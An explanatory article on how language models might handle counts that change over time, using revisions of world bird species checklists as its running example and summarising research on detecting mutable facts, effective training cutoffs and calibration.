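# How language models should answer questions whose correct number keeps changing

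## Why some counts have no fixed answer

The number of bird species in the world is a moving estimate, which means that the people who maintain it give their best current answer and expect to revise it. Many ordinary factual questions have answers of this kind. The population of a country, the number of known moons of Saturn and the number of species on Earth all depend on when someone asks, what exactly they want to count and whose figures they accept. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that ends at some date, so a model that confidently states a number from that text may be giving an outdated figure. How a model should answer depends a good deal on why the number changes, and birds are a convenient example because ornithologists record the changes.

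They do so in checklists, which are lists of recognised species published in dated versions. One of the main world lists is the eBird/Clements Checklist. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology maintains it for projects including eBird, a database of birdwatchers' sightings. The Lab revises the list and announces a new total each year. eBird (2022) reported 10,906 species, eBird (2023) 11,017, eBird (2024) 11,145 and eBird (2025) 11,167.

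### What moved the bird total

Most changes in the species count come from splits, which divide one recognised species into several, and lumps, which merge several into one. The annual notices give the number of each, along with the number of species added to the list for other reasons.

| eBird/Clements update | Gained by splits | Lost by lumps | Newly described or newly recognised | Net change | Total |
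|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 118 | 41 | 5 | +82 | 10,906 |
| 2023 | 124 | 16 | 3 | +111 | 11,017 |
| 2024 | 141 | 16 | 3 | +128 | 11,145 |
| 2025 | 40 | 18 | 0 | +22 | 11,167 |

The world bird list has grown by 343 species since 2021, mostly because committees reclassified birds that ornithologists already knew. Over the four updates, splits added 423 species and lumps removed 91. Only 11 of the 434 additions, about one in forty, were newly described or newly recognised.

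A few decisions can account for much of a year's change. In 2024 eBird split the Common Cicadabird thirteen ways and the House Wren seven ways, which added 18 species to its list (a thirteen-way split adds twelve because the list already included the original species). In Indonesia that year, splits added 31 species and lumps removed five. The 2025 losses were even more concentrated, with three lumps accounting for 16 of the 18 species lost: a seven-way lump of the Imperial Cormorant, a seven-way lump of the Little Shrikethrush and a five-way lump of the Black-eared Catbird.

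Reclassification can change a species count without any change in the birds. When eBird lumped three redpoll species into one in 2024, it kept the former species as identifiable groups within the new one. A birdwatcher's record of a Hoary Redpoll therefore survived under a different label, but their species total might still have fallen by one.

Even the small column of new species overstates the number of discoveries. Of its three additions for 2024, eBird calls only one newly described, and a newly described bird may have been in the records for decades. The Argentine channel Canal 26's *En 1960, creyeron que era un pájaro común de Brasil* (2026) describes one case, *Hylophilus moxensis*, a small greenish songbird of the flooded savannas of northern Bolivia. Ornithologists recorded it in 1960 but mistook the birds for isolated populations of two Brazilian species, an error that took sixty-six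 years to correct. A team led by Paul van Els later compared one mitochondrial gene and three nuclear genes, along with eye colour, plumage and song. They concluded that the Bolivian lineage had separated about 6.6 million years ago, well before the two Brazilian species separated from each other about 3.5 million years ago.

The pace of change has an administrative explanation. From 2022, the keepers of the main world bird lists worked together to resolve their disagreements and produce a single consensus list. They had assessed about 50% of the world's bird species by the 2022 update and about 85% by the 2023 update, and by the 2024 update they had decided every species-level difference. eBird adopted these decisions in its own list as they were made. The review probably explains much of that list's large gains from 2022 to 2024, and the gain fell to 22 species in the year after the review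 ended. A steady trend in a count like this can end when a committee finishes its work. Someone who had projected the average gain of the three earlier years (107 a year) forward would have expected 11,252 species in 2025, which is 85 too many.

### Where the lists disagree

That joint review produced AviList, a free world checklist first released on 11 June 2025. According to AviList, version 2025 recognises 11,131 species in 2,376 genera, and its makers resolved over 1,000 species-level disagreements among existing checklists. Cornell's total for the same year is 11,167, a difference of 36 species, even though overlapping groups of experts prepared the two lists and were trying to agree.

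The gap between totals understates how much lists can differ. If one list splits an owl species in two and another splits a wren species instead, their totals match but they disagree about both birds. This is how checklists could have more than a thousand disagreements even though their totals were broadly similar. Two sources with the same total therefore do not necessarily confirm each other.

AviList (2026), a notice for the list's first anniversary, describes two phases of work. In the first, experts from three global and two regional checklists identified and debated each discrepancy, then passed it to a Taxonomic Committee to decide. In the second, regional advisory groups review old and new evidence and send written recommendations to the committee, which may decide differently. A new version is due each September or October. The website now shows the proposals awaiting a decision,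 so anyone can see which parts of the list are likely to change next, but not how.

According to AviList, the IOC World Bird List (the list of the International Ornithologists' Union) and the Clements Checklist stopped making independent taxonomic updates when AviList launched, while the conservation organisation BirdLife International was still aligning its own list. eBird expected its list to match AviList completely by October 2026. A single list would remove one source of disagreement, but the total would still change because the committee meets to revise the list.

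Lists can also differ because organizations adopt the same change at different times. eBird split the Whimbrel, a long-billed shorebird, into a Eurasian and a Hudsonian species in its 2025 update. The American Birding Association (ABA), which keeps a list of birds for its own defined area, followed in January 2026. According to ABA's *Listing & Taxonomy*, the Whimbrel split, a Yellow Warbler split and a first record of the Waved Albatross raised that list to 1,161 species. The American Ornithological Society split the Whimbrel in October 2026. For about a year, the number of whimbrel species depended on which list was used.

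The ABA's total also changed for two different reasons. Two of the three additions came from reclassification, and the third, the albatross, came from the first recorded sighting of that bird in the area the list covers.

### One egret, and what it does to a total

The same thing happened to the Great Egret, a familiar large white heron found on every continent with suitable wetlands. On 20 October 2026 the American Ornithological Society, which has published a checklist of North American birds since 1886, separated the American population from the Old World one. According to the society's *Split Decisions, With a First for Guatemala* (2026), the bird of the Americas is now the American Egret, *Ardea egretta*. The Old World bird keeps the scientific name *Ardea alba*.

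A checklist gains a species from the Great Egret split only if it accepts the split. The most detailed account of which checklists have done so is Birdfolio's *Great Egret split* (2026), which deserves some caution because Birdfolio is a company that turns birdwatchers' lists into printed books. According to Birdfolio, AviList's 2026 version still lists one Great Egret because its committee is waiting until someone resolves the classification of the Old World egrets. eBird began rolling out its 2026 update on 27 October, but its treatment of the egret was not public when Birdfolio checked on 31 October. Birdfolio gives no species total for either 2026 edition, so the latest sourced totals are 11,131 and 11,167, both from versions that have already been superseded.

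The evidence for the split varies in strength. In the breeding season, the bills of Old World birds turn completely black, while those of American birds keep a yellow lower half. The breeding plumes also differ, as do the flight calls, which are a croak in the Americas and a rattle elsewhere. The genetic evidence is weaker. According to Birdfolio's account of the proposal, it consists of short DNA barcodes, and nobody has sampled the African birds. The three people who wrote the proposal agreed about the American bird but disagreed about whether the Asian population should also be a species. If the Society had accepted that second split, a world list that follows the Society would have gained two species instead of one.

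The checklists of 1886, 1895 and 1910 already treated the American Egret as a separate species. By 1931 it had become part of the Old World species, and in 2026 it became a separate species again. An answer of "two" was therefore right on the American list in 1910, wrong for much of the following century, and is now right again. A classification can return to an earlier version, even though newer information in a reference work is usually more accurate.

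A decision can also change the world total without changing a regional one. In the same supplement, the Society divided the Great Horned Owl into four species, three of them endemic to South America. A world list that adopts this split gains three species, but the Society's own checklist gains none because it covers only North America, Central America and the Caribbean.

### How different is different enough

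These disputes depend partly on how different two populations must be to count as two species, which no amount of fieldwork can fully settle. A traditional test, the biological species concept, is whether they interbreed, and biologists can sometimes observe this in the wild. The Marsh Wren, which the Society's 2026 supplement also divided into an eastern and a western species, is about as clear a case as this test can offer. Infobae's *Durante décadas fue considerada mexicana, pero un estudio genético cambió su identidad* (2026) quotes Terry Chesser, who chairs the responsible committee, on the marshes of southern Saskatchewan, where both forms nest close together. They sing different songs there, individuals that sing both are rare, and the genetic data point to strong selection against hybrids.

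When two populations do not meet, as with egrets on opposite sides of the Atlantic, a committee has to judge from voice, plumage, bill colour and DNA whether they would interbreed if they did, or whether they differ about as much as accepted species do. Reasonable people draw the line in different places. eBird describes its split of the Red Grouse of Britain and Ireland from the Willow Ptarmigan as controversial. The grouse keeps its red plumage all year, but the other differences, including the calls, are minimal. AviList's committee also split it, partly because of a recent analysis. eBird separated two African coucals in 2024 even though they regularly hybridise across a broad zone where they meet. When eBird split the Burmese Collared-Dove from the Eurasian one in 2022, its editors remarked that the two look like very different birds, but noted that the North and South American committees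 still treated them as one species.

Other biologists use a phylogenetic species concept, which gives interbreeding much less weight and defines a species as roughly the smallest population with its own ancestry that one can consistently tell apart from its relatives. Many populations that the usual checklists treat as subspecies would then count as species, so the total would rise even if no one discovered a new bird. To estimate by how much, a researcher can draw a random sample of species from an existing list, count the distinguishable populations in each, and multiply the average by the number of species on the list. At an average of 1.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, AviList's 11,131 species would become about 16,700.

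Ordinary bird lists already show signs of further splits to come. In 2025 eBird split the Squirrel Cuckoo of tropical America in two, and its editors immediately warned that a deep genetic division within one of the two resulting species makes another split likely. They have left that split out until the case for it is complete. The published total is therefore meant to count only the species accepted so far under a particular standard, not every population that might qualify.

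### Four reasons a number moves

The count of bird species changes mainly because people reclassify birds they already know about. Other numbers change for different reasons, and the differences matter when a person or a language model has to judge an old figure.

Some counts change because the thing being counted changes. The human population changes with every birth and death, so an accurate count would be out of date before anyone could publish it. Numbers like this tend to change smoothly, at a rate that demographers can estimate, so a figure that was right for its date is still useful because one can adjust it for the change since then. If a town had 50,000 people two years ago and has been growing by about 1% a year, 51,000 is a sensible guess today.

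Other counts change because the record grows. When astronomers report a new moon of Saturn, the moon has usually been there all along, and only the catalogue has changed. The word "known" in "how many known moons" makes the question about the catalogue. The Waved Albatross on the ABA's list is a small example of the same thing, as is a bird that nobody had collected before. Totals of this kind mostly rise, and they jump when a survey team publishes a batch of finds, so an old figure is usually a minimum.

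Counts of bird species can change because of reclassification. They can fall as easily as rise, as the 91 species lost through mergers with other species show, and they change on the day a revision is published. Similarly, the Solar System went from nine planets to eight in 2006 because the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. An old count may still be correct under the old definition, unlike last year's population figure, which can no longer be correct for today.

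Finally, some totals are unknown, and every published figure for them is an inference. Nobody has a complete list of the species on Earth, so biologists extrapolate from the part they have sampled, and the assumption they use can affect the result more than the sample does. Suppose a team collects 1,000 species of beetle in one stretch of forest. If the team assumes that the forest holds 1% of the world's beetle species, the world total is 100,000. If it assumes 0.1%, the total is a million. A later estimate may therefore differ from an earlier one only because the method differs, and it isn't necessarily better.

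Such an estimate also depends on how species are defined. Bacteria do not reproduce by mating, so the interbreeding test cannot sort them into species. Microbiologists commonly group them by genetic similarity instead, and must choose how similar two bacteria have to be to count as the same species. The total can therefore depend more on whether microbes are included, and how finely they are divided, than on the results of any survey of animals and plants.

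Real questions often mix these reasons. A national population figure for today is partly an inference, because censuses come years apart and statisticians fill the interval with registrations and models. The number of Saturn's moons would also depend on a definition if astronomers had to set a minimum size for a moon. *Hylophilus moxensis* was both an addition to the record and a change in classification. A small change in wording can also turn one kind of question into another. "How many bird species does AviList v2025 contain?" has an answer that anyone can look up. The answer to "How many bird species are there?" depends on the disputed definition of a species, and no list can provide the answer to "How many bird species remain undescribed?"

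If a figure follows a steady trend, a language model can project it past the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no text. It can project a checklist total only loosely, if at all, because the next value depends on decisions that a committee has yet to make. For an inferred total, the newest figure may deserve no more trust than an older one based on a sounder method.

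### Calibration without a fixed right answer

Researchers who study how language models express uncertainty usually begin with calibration: agreement between how sure an answer sounds, or the probability it states, and how often such answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches a probability of 80% to each answer. If 80 turn out right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 60 do, it is overconfident. Written out, with *a* for the model's answer, *y* for the correct answer and *p* for the stated probability, perfect calibration requires, for every value of *p*:

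P(*a* = *y* | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

The *y* in this formula has no date or source attached. That does no harm for the boiling point of water at sea level or the year of a battle, but the correct bird count depends on both. The answer "11,145" matched the eBird list from its 2024 update until its 2025 update, and it never matched AviList v2025. The reference number is therefore *y*(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the source and *t* is the time, and the formula does not specify which *s* and *t* to use.

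This omission can change whether a model is judged well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about counts, giving each answer a probability of 90%, and 90 are right that day. Its calibration looks perfect. A year later, the maintainers of the underlying lists have revised 30 of the numbers, including 27 that the model had right. Only 63 of its answers match the new figures, so the same model now looks badly overconfident. If the questions were about the numbers on the day of marking, it is fair to say that the model should have allowed for revisions and stated lower probabilities. But if they were about the numbers on the day of the answers, the first score already included all of the model's mistakes.

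Naming the list and the date removes most of the ambiguity. "AviList v2025 lists 11,131 species" was true in June 2025 and stayed true when the 2026 version came out, because it describes a dated document. "There are 11,131 bird species" was open to dispute from the start, since eBird's total for the same year differed by 36. Anyone scoring a stated probability for the second claim would first have to choose a list on the speaker's behalf, whereas the first claim already has a fixed right answer.

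Maintainers can revise even a named version after its release, so its counts may shift slightly, though far less than they do from a year's splits. AviList v2025 launched with 2,376 genera (the groups one rank above species). Seventeen days later, AviList's *v2025 errata* (2025) corrected the placement of two small parrots, which removed a genus and left 2,375. The species count did not change. In June 2026 the AviList team also replaced the v2025 spreadsheet with a minor revision, v2025b, which by AviList's account changed no taxonomy.

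A more serious objection to answering with a list and a date is that it answers a narrower question than most people ask. Someone who wants to know how many kinds of bird exist rarely has a checklist in mind. A model can be nearly certain about what AviList v2025 contains and still have good reason to be unsure how many species exist, since that depends partly on where biologists draw the line between species. The two claims therefore need separate probabilities. If a model says that it is "95% sure there are 11,131 bird species", it is unclear whether the 95% means that it has recalled the list correctly, that the next edition will have the same total, or that the committee has found every species there is. A figure of 95% could well be right for the first of these, but not for the other two.

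False precision is the related fault of giving more digits, or a narrower range, than the evidence supports. Whether a number is too precise depends on the claim being made. All five digits of 11,167 are justified as a count of the species on the 2025 eBird list, because someone can count the rows. But if the same number is given as the total number of bird species that exist, the last two digits suggest a certainty that nobody has. Another list prepared that year differs by 36, and the eBird total has changed by between 22 and 128 in each of its last four updates.

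Experts make this mistake too. eBird says in a single sentence that its 2025 list is "99.993% aligned" with AviList and that just a few dozen species do not match. Both figures cannot be right if they refer to species, because 0.007% of 11,167 species is less than one species. With 36 mismatches, the smallest number the two totals allow, the agreement would be about 99.7%.

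## Deciding whether a remembered number is out of date

A language model that answers from memory can't check its number against a source, but it can judge three things before giving the number: whether this kind of number changes, what date the remembered figure is from, and how much the true figure has probably changed since then. For example, a model that remembers 11,017 bird species has the right total for eBird's 2023 list, but how useful that total is in a later year depends on how well the model can estimate what has changed since.

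### Recognising that the answer moves

A question is evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if its answer changes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether models can tell the two apart. They built EverGreenQA, a dataset of 4,757 questions in seven languages, including Russian, English, Arabic and Chinese. Most of the questions came from users of an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 generated another 1,449. Trained linguists labelled the users' questions and wrote the correct answers. In most subjects, they treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years.

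The team then showed twelve language models ten labelled examples and had them classify the 1,270 test questions. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the questions a model calls mutable that are) and recall (the share of all mutable questions that the model identifies).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model calls 100 questions mutable and is right about 80 of them, but the test contains 160 mutable questions. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Weighted F1 averages this score with the F1 for evergreen questions, weighting each by the number of questions of that type in the test.

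| Method | Weighted F1, mean of seven languages |
|---|---|
| EG-E5, a classifier trained on EverGreenQA | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

The best chat models scored close to the far smaller specialised classifier. Some of the classifier's lead probably comes from having learned how these particular linguists classified borderline cases. All of these models are now old, so the scores are better evidence that the task is feasible than of how well current models do it.

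The line between mutable and evergreen questions can be debatable. One of the classifier's listed errors was labelling "How many species of elephants currently live on the planet?" as mutable when the linguists had labelled it evergreen. The classifier arguably had the better answer, because zoologists have counted either two or three living species, depending on whether they treat Africa's forest elephants as a separate one. As with bird species, though on a smaller scale, the count depends on classification and is easy to mistake for a fixed fact.

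A model might also show that an answer moves by being less sure of it. To check this, Pletenev and colleagues took 400 questions, half evergreen and half mutable, and measured uncertainty in two standard ways. Both rely on the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text were to the model:

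perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) )

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *x*ₜ as it came up. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If the model was certain of every token, it is 1. Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

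The sum covers every token *w* in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens each have half. The team averaged the entropy over all positions in the answer.

Across eleven models, the correlations between these uncertainty measures and the linguists' labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B, the best chat model when asked directly, had some of the weakest correlations, at 0.20 and 0.21. Because a model's uncertainty is a poor indicator of whether an answer changes over time, developers should have the model classify the question explicitly.

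GPT-4o's web searches seem to follow the same distinction. The team asked it the 400 questions through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with the two indicators of mutability, the linguists' labels and the classifier's predictions. The correlations with uncertainty were only 0.20 to 0.36, but those uncertainty measures appear to come from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have played a larger part. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o had learned to recognise changing facts or was following a simpler rule, such as searching whenever a question contains the word "current".

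An earlier study, *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), found clearer signs inside models of whether a fact can change. It divided about 47,000 queries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into three groups. Some had one permanent answer, some had several permanent answers (such as the countries that border France), and some had answers that change (such as the club a footballer plays for). The second group served as a control, because a model trained on text about a footballer's old and new clubs has also seen several answers to one question. If models were less confident about changing facts merely because they had seen several answers, their confidence should be equally low for France's neighbours.

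In one study, Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for facts with one permanent answer, 0.41 for facts with several permanent answers and 0.28 for facts that change. For the chat version, the figures were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. The chat version was therefore almost as confident about changing facts as about permanent ones, although it answered the changing ones much less accurately. The other two pairs of models in the study kept a clear gap in confidence after similar tuning, so tuning does not always have this effect.

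Fierro and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' internal activations. The probes distinguished changing facts from permanent ones with 74% to 89% accuracy, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the wording of the question templates. But categories taken from a database transfer poorly to questions that people actually ask. When Pletenev and colleagues tried a classifier based on MuLan's categories on EverGreenQA, it scored only 0.340. They suggest that some relations MuLan treats as permanent, such as which cities are twinned, can change. More encouragingly, models in MuLan's experiments accepted a new answer supplied in the prompt more readily when the fact was a changing one. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reran the experiments and confirmed this.

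People who write tests for language models also overlook answers that change. Pletenev and colleagues found that, on average, about 10% of the questions in six widely used question-answering benchmarks had answers that change over time. In Natural Questions, 18% did. They list examples whose reference answers were wrong by 2025.

| Question, shortened | Benchmark and year | Reference answer | Answer in 2025 |
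|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the Greek Super League | SQuAD, 2020 | 18 | 14 |
| Population of the city that includes Yau Ma Tei North | HotpotQA, 2018 | 7.2 million | 7.4 million |
| World ranking of the university Ibrahim Shihata attended | MuSiQue, 2022 | 551–600 | 350 |
| Host of the next Winter Olympics | Natural Questions, 2015 | Beijing | Milan |
| Largest economy in Africa | SQuAD, 2020 | Nigeria | South Africa |
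| Fifth in line to the throne | TriviaQA, 2017 | Princess Beatrice | Prince Harry |

The answers to all six questions change over time, but some old answers are much further off than others. The population figure is less than 3% too low after seven years. The old number of football teams is 29% too high, and no trend would have predicted the change because somebody decided to make it. The Olympic host changes completely, but on a schedule that anyone can look up years in advance.

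Because a yes/no label cannot express how quickly an answer changes, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that should change within an hour to answers that should never change. They also marked questions whose pace of change varies. For instance, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Six open models, given no examples, chose the right class 29% to 40% of the time and came within one class 60% to 76% of the time. Random guessing would choose the right class about 8% of the time.

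These scores partly measure whether the models agree with another model. The reference label for each question was the most common of 13 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and graduate students who checked a sample of 240 questions agreed with 76% of the labels. The six models, which include Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, are also well behind current ones. Still, the finer classes are the right idea for counts, because a checklist published once a year and a population that changes every minute need different treatment, even though both are mutable.

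Neither scheme covers a number that differs between sources on the same day. A model that classifies the answer only as mutable might treat eBird's larger bird total for 2025 as an update of AviList's, when the two come from different lists. DynamicQA, the other dataset that *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* reran, does have one class for disputed facts and another for facts that change with time. A model would need to treat the bird count as both disputed and changing.

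A model can recognise that an answer changes over time without knowing whether its own number is wrong. Pletenev and colleagues tested whether their classifier's prediction of whether a question's answer changes could identify which benchmark questions Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On its own, the prediction scored between 0.47 and 0.52. Adding it to uncertainty measures often improved them, usually slightly. Most of the benchmark questions were evergreen, so staleness could explain only a few of the model's errors, but many mutable questions also have answers that have not changed yet. To judge whether an answer has changed, a model needs some idea of how old its number is.

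### Estimating the number's age

A remembered number may be much older than the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff is not a reliable way to date it. A model's knowledge of a particular subject can effectively stop years before the cutoff its developer states, and this earlier date is the effective cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely, and presents a way to measure it without access to the training data.

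One study collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, which it does if it was trained on that text or something very similar. The month with the lowest average perplexity therefore indicates which version the model learned best. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, that month was March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019.

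Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to two causes by searching the training data for near-copies of the articles. First, a web crawl from 2023 picks up many pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Second, deduplication software misses many duplicates, including some that differ only in spacing. Old versions therefore appear repeatedly, while the new official copy usually appears once. The Pile avoided this problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

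Bird totals probably have the same problem. An article that gave eBird's total as 10,906 in 2022 remained available after the total rose to 11,017 a year later, and other sites could keep copying the old number.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lag in models' answers. The team used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers since 2000, and compared models' answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2 has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 but 55.9 when the team compared each of its answers with the year that fit best, which means it often gave an answer that had once been right.

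Even so, the model contained some of the newer answers. Adding the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" and a few dated examples raised the score for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, raised it to 27.9 without any date in the question. The team chose 5,000 training questions that the model could already answer correctly some of the time, to bring out existing knowledge instead of teaching new facts. Another version, trained to name the year of its latest knowledge before answering, scored a little lower for 2022, at 25.7, but gave the most answers that had been right in some year. Naming the year also lets the reader judge how old the answer is.

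These results may not fully apply to counts. Zhao and colleagues kept only a tenth of the questions whose answers were numbers or very common phrases, so most of their questions have other kinds of answers.

The lag persists in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on several of them. Llama 3.1 8B, with a training cutoff of December 2023, best matched the Wikipedia of May 2019. OLMo 2 7B, with the same cutoff, best matched that of September 2018. Across 13 models, including older ones, the average difference from the training cutoff was 2.71 years. The paper treats this difference as error because the goal is to estimate the training cutoff, but the difference is also useful for judging how old a remembered fact might be. It is only a rough guide to any single number, since it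 describes the wording of thousands of articles.

The same paper used verb tense to measure what year models take to be the present. The team gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2021 there", and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. On average, this year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. When asked directly, chat-tuned models also gave a year within about one year of the end of their training data. A model may therefore treat the end of its training data as the present, even though many of the facts it remembers are older.

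Telling a model the date only partly corrects this. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, the models changed the year they stated to match it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match it in only 1.7%. Including today's date in a model's instructions gives it the information to work out how much time has passed, but these results suggest that developers should not assume it will do so unprompted. It is probably safer to tell the model explicitly to subtract the date of the figure from today's date.

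To work out how old a remembered number is, the model also needs to know its training cutoff, but the cutoff it reports is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers state with those that models report and those estimated by testing each model. Each estimate is a date at which an algorithm detected a change in the model's test results, so a model can have more than one.

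| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Estimates from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023 and August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324 version) | Not stated | September 2023 | July 2024 |

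All four models gave a date earlier than the latest estimate. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was nine months before the developer's date, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was nineteen months before. One plausible reason is that people keep writing about a period for years, so the training text has little about the last months before a cutoff. The two estimates for each Claude model would fit this, since they suggest that knowledge becomes sparse before it ends. A developer can avoid relying on the model's guess by putting the training cutoff in its instructions, as long as the model treats it as the latest possible date for a remembered number.

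Models have a harder time judging whether they know a particular fact. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two older models on 2,226 facts, comparing how often they answered correctly with how often they claimed to know the answer. As the title suggests, a model's claim to know something is weak evidence that it does.

### Why a stale number can sound certain

A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works poorly for stale numbers, because agreement largely reflects how often each number appeared in the training text. For example, a model's training text might give eBird's total as 10,906 in 600 places, 11,017 in 300 and 11,145 in 100, because the older figures have had longer to spread. If the model gave these answers in the same proportions, about six in ten would be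 10,906, the oldest figure.

Chat systems often use a setting called temperature to make the most likely answer even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so the three shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely answer, so every sample is 10,906, which is two editions older than the newest number in the training text. Real models do not copy their training text in exact proportion, but the example shows that samples can agree perfectly on an outdated answer.

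In this example the model has seen the newer number but favours the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) calls this parametric temporal conflict. According to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), four open models scored the previous holder of a position above the newer one in 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes studied, even though they could still produce the newer name. Adding one line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these cases. The problem may well be more common for bird totals, because a revised checklist gets far less news coverage than a change of president.

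If the number changed after training, no prompt can recover the new one, and the model's confidence gives almost no warning. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for detecting which facts had changed since six models' training ended. It used 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. One method, semantic entropy, measures how much ten answers to the same question agree, by grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy across the groups. This and the other standard methods had AUROC scores of 0.49 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

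This fits the weak correlations that Pletenev and colleagues found. Models are slightly less confident about the kinds of fact that change, perhaps because their training text contains conflicting answers. Nothing similar in that text would lower their confidence in the particular facts that changed after it ended.

Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a probe trained to detect outdated facts from a model's internal activations. It scored 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it had not seen in training. They also asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The probe gave the model with the earlier cutoff a higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. A model cannot contain information about events after its training, so the probe presumably detects signs that often accompany change, such as how little the model has learned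 about the year in question.

The method would be useful for flagging outdated counts if it worked on them too, but the study covers only who holds a position or owns something. The six models are fairly old, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which developers have but ordinary users of a commercial chatbot do not.

### Estimating the drift

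Once a model has a date for its number, it can estimate how far the true figure has moved:

estimate for today = remembered number + average yearly change × years since

eBird's total rose by 82, 111, 128 and 22 in its last four updates, an average of about 86 a year, or 0.8%. A model that remembers the 2023 total of 11,017 is 150 species below the 2025 total, which is an error of 1.3%. This is a realistic case. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024, and eBird usually publishes its update in October. Even if GPT-5 remembered everything up to its cutoff, the newest total it could know would be the one from 2023.

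Adding two years at 86 species a year gives 11,189, only 22 too many, but that average includes the changes of 2024 and 2025, which would not be available to a model whose data ends with the 2023 total. A fair test uses only the changes before the model's cutoff, counting from the 2022 update.

| Latest total the model remembers | Average yearly change it could know | Projection for 2025 | Error if it projects | Error if it repeats the old total |
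|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,906 (2022) | 82 | 11,152 | −15 | −261 |
| 11,017 (2023) | 96.5 | 11,210 | +43 | −150 |
| 11,145 (2024) | 107 | 11,252 | +85 | −22 |

Projecting makes the two older totals much more accurate. It makes the newest one less accurate, because growth slowed sharply after the joint review of the world's bird lists ended. The results illustrate that a longer gap gives the average more chance to outweigh one unusual year. However, three calculations for a single year cannot establish a general rule, and the very small error in the first row is partly luck.

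A projection is useful for judging the remembered number, but even a good one should not replace it in the answer. No edition of the eBird list has contained 11,210 species, so a model that gave this projected figure as the total would be inventing a fact. It could instead say that eBird listed 11,017 species in 2023 and that the total has probably grown by one or two hundred since.

A model can also use drift to judge whether a number's age or its source is likely to cause the larger error. The eBird and AviList totals for 2025 differed by 36 species, which is about five months of average growth on the eBird list. Age is therefore likely to cause a larger error than the choice of list when a number is two or three years old, though the choice of list may matter more for a number from the latest edition.

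Projecting from past values can fail when a number changes by decision. In 2025 Vietnam reorganised its administrative units, and *ViAdminShift* tests models on the units that changed, using the unchanged units as a comparison. A model that projected the number of units from earlier years could not have anticipated the reform. In such cases a long record of small changes can make a model too confident, because the record contains no comparable reform.

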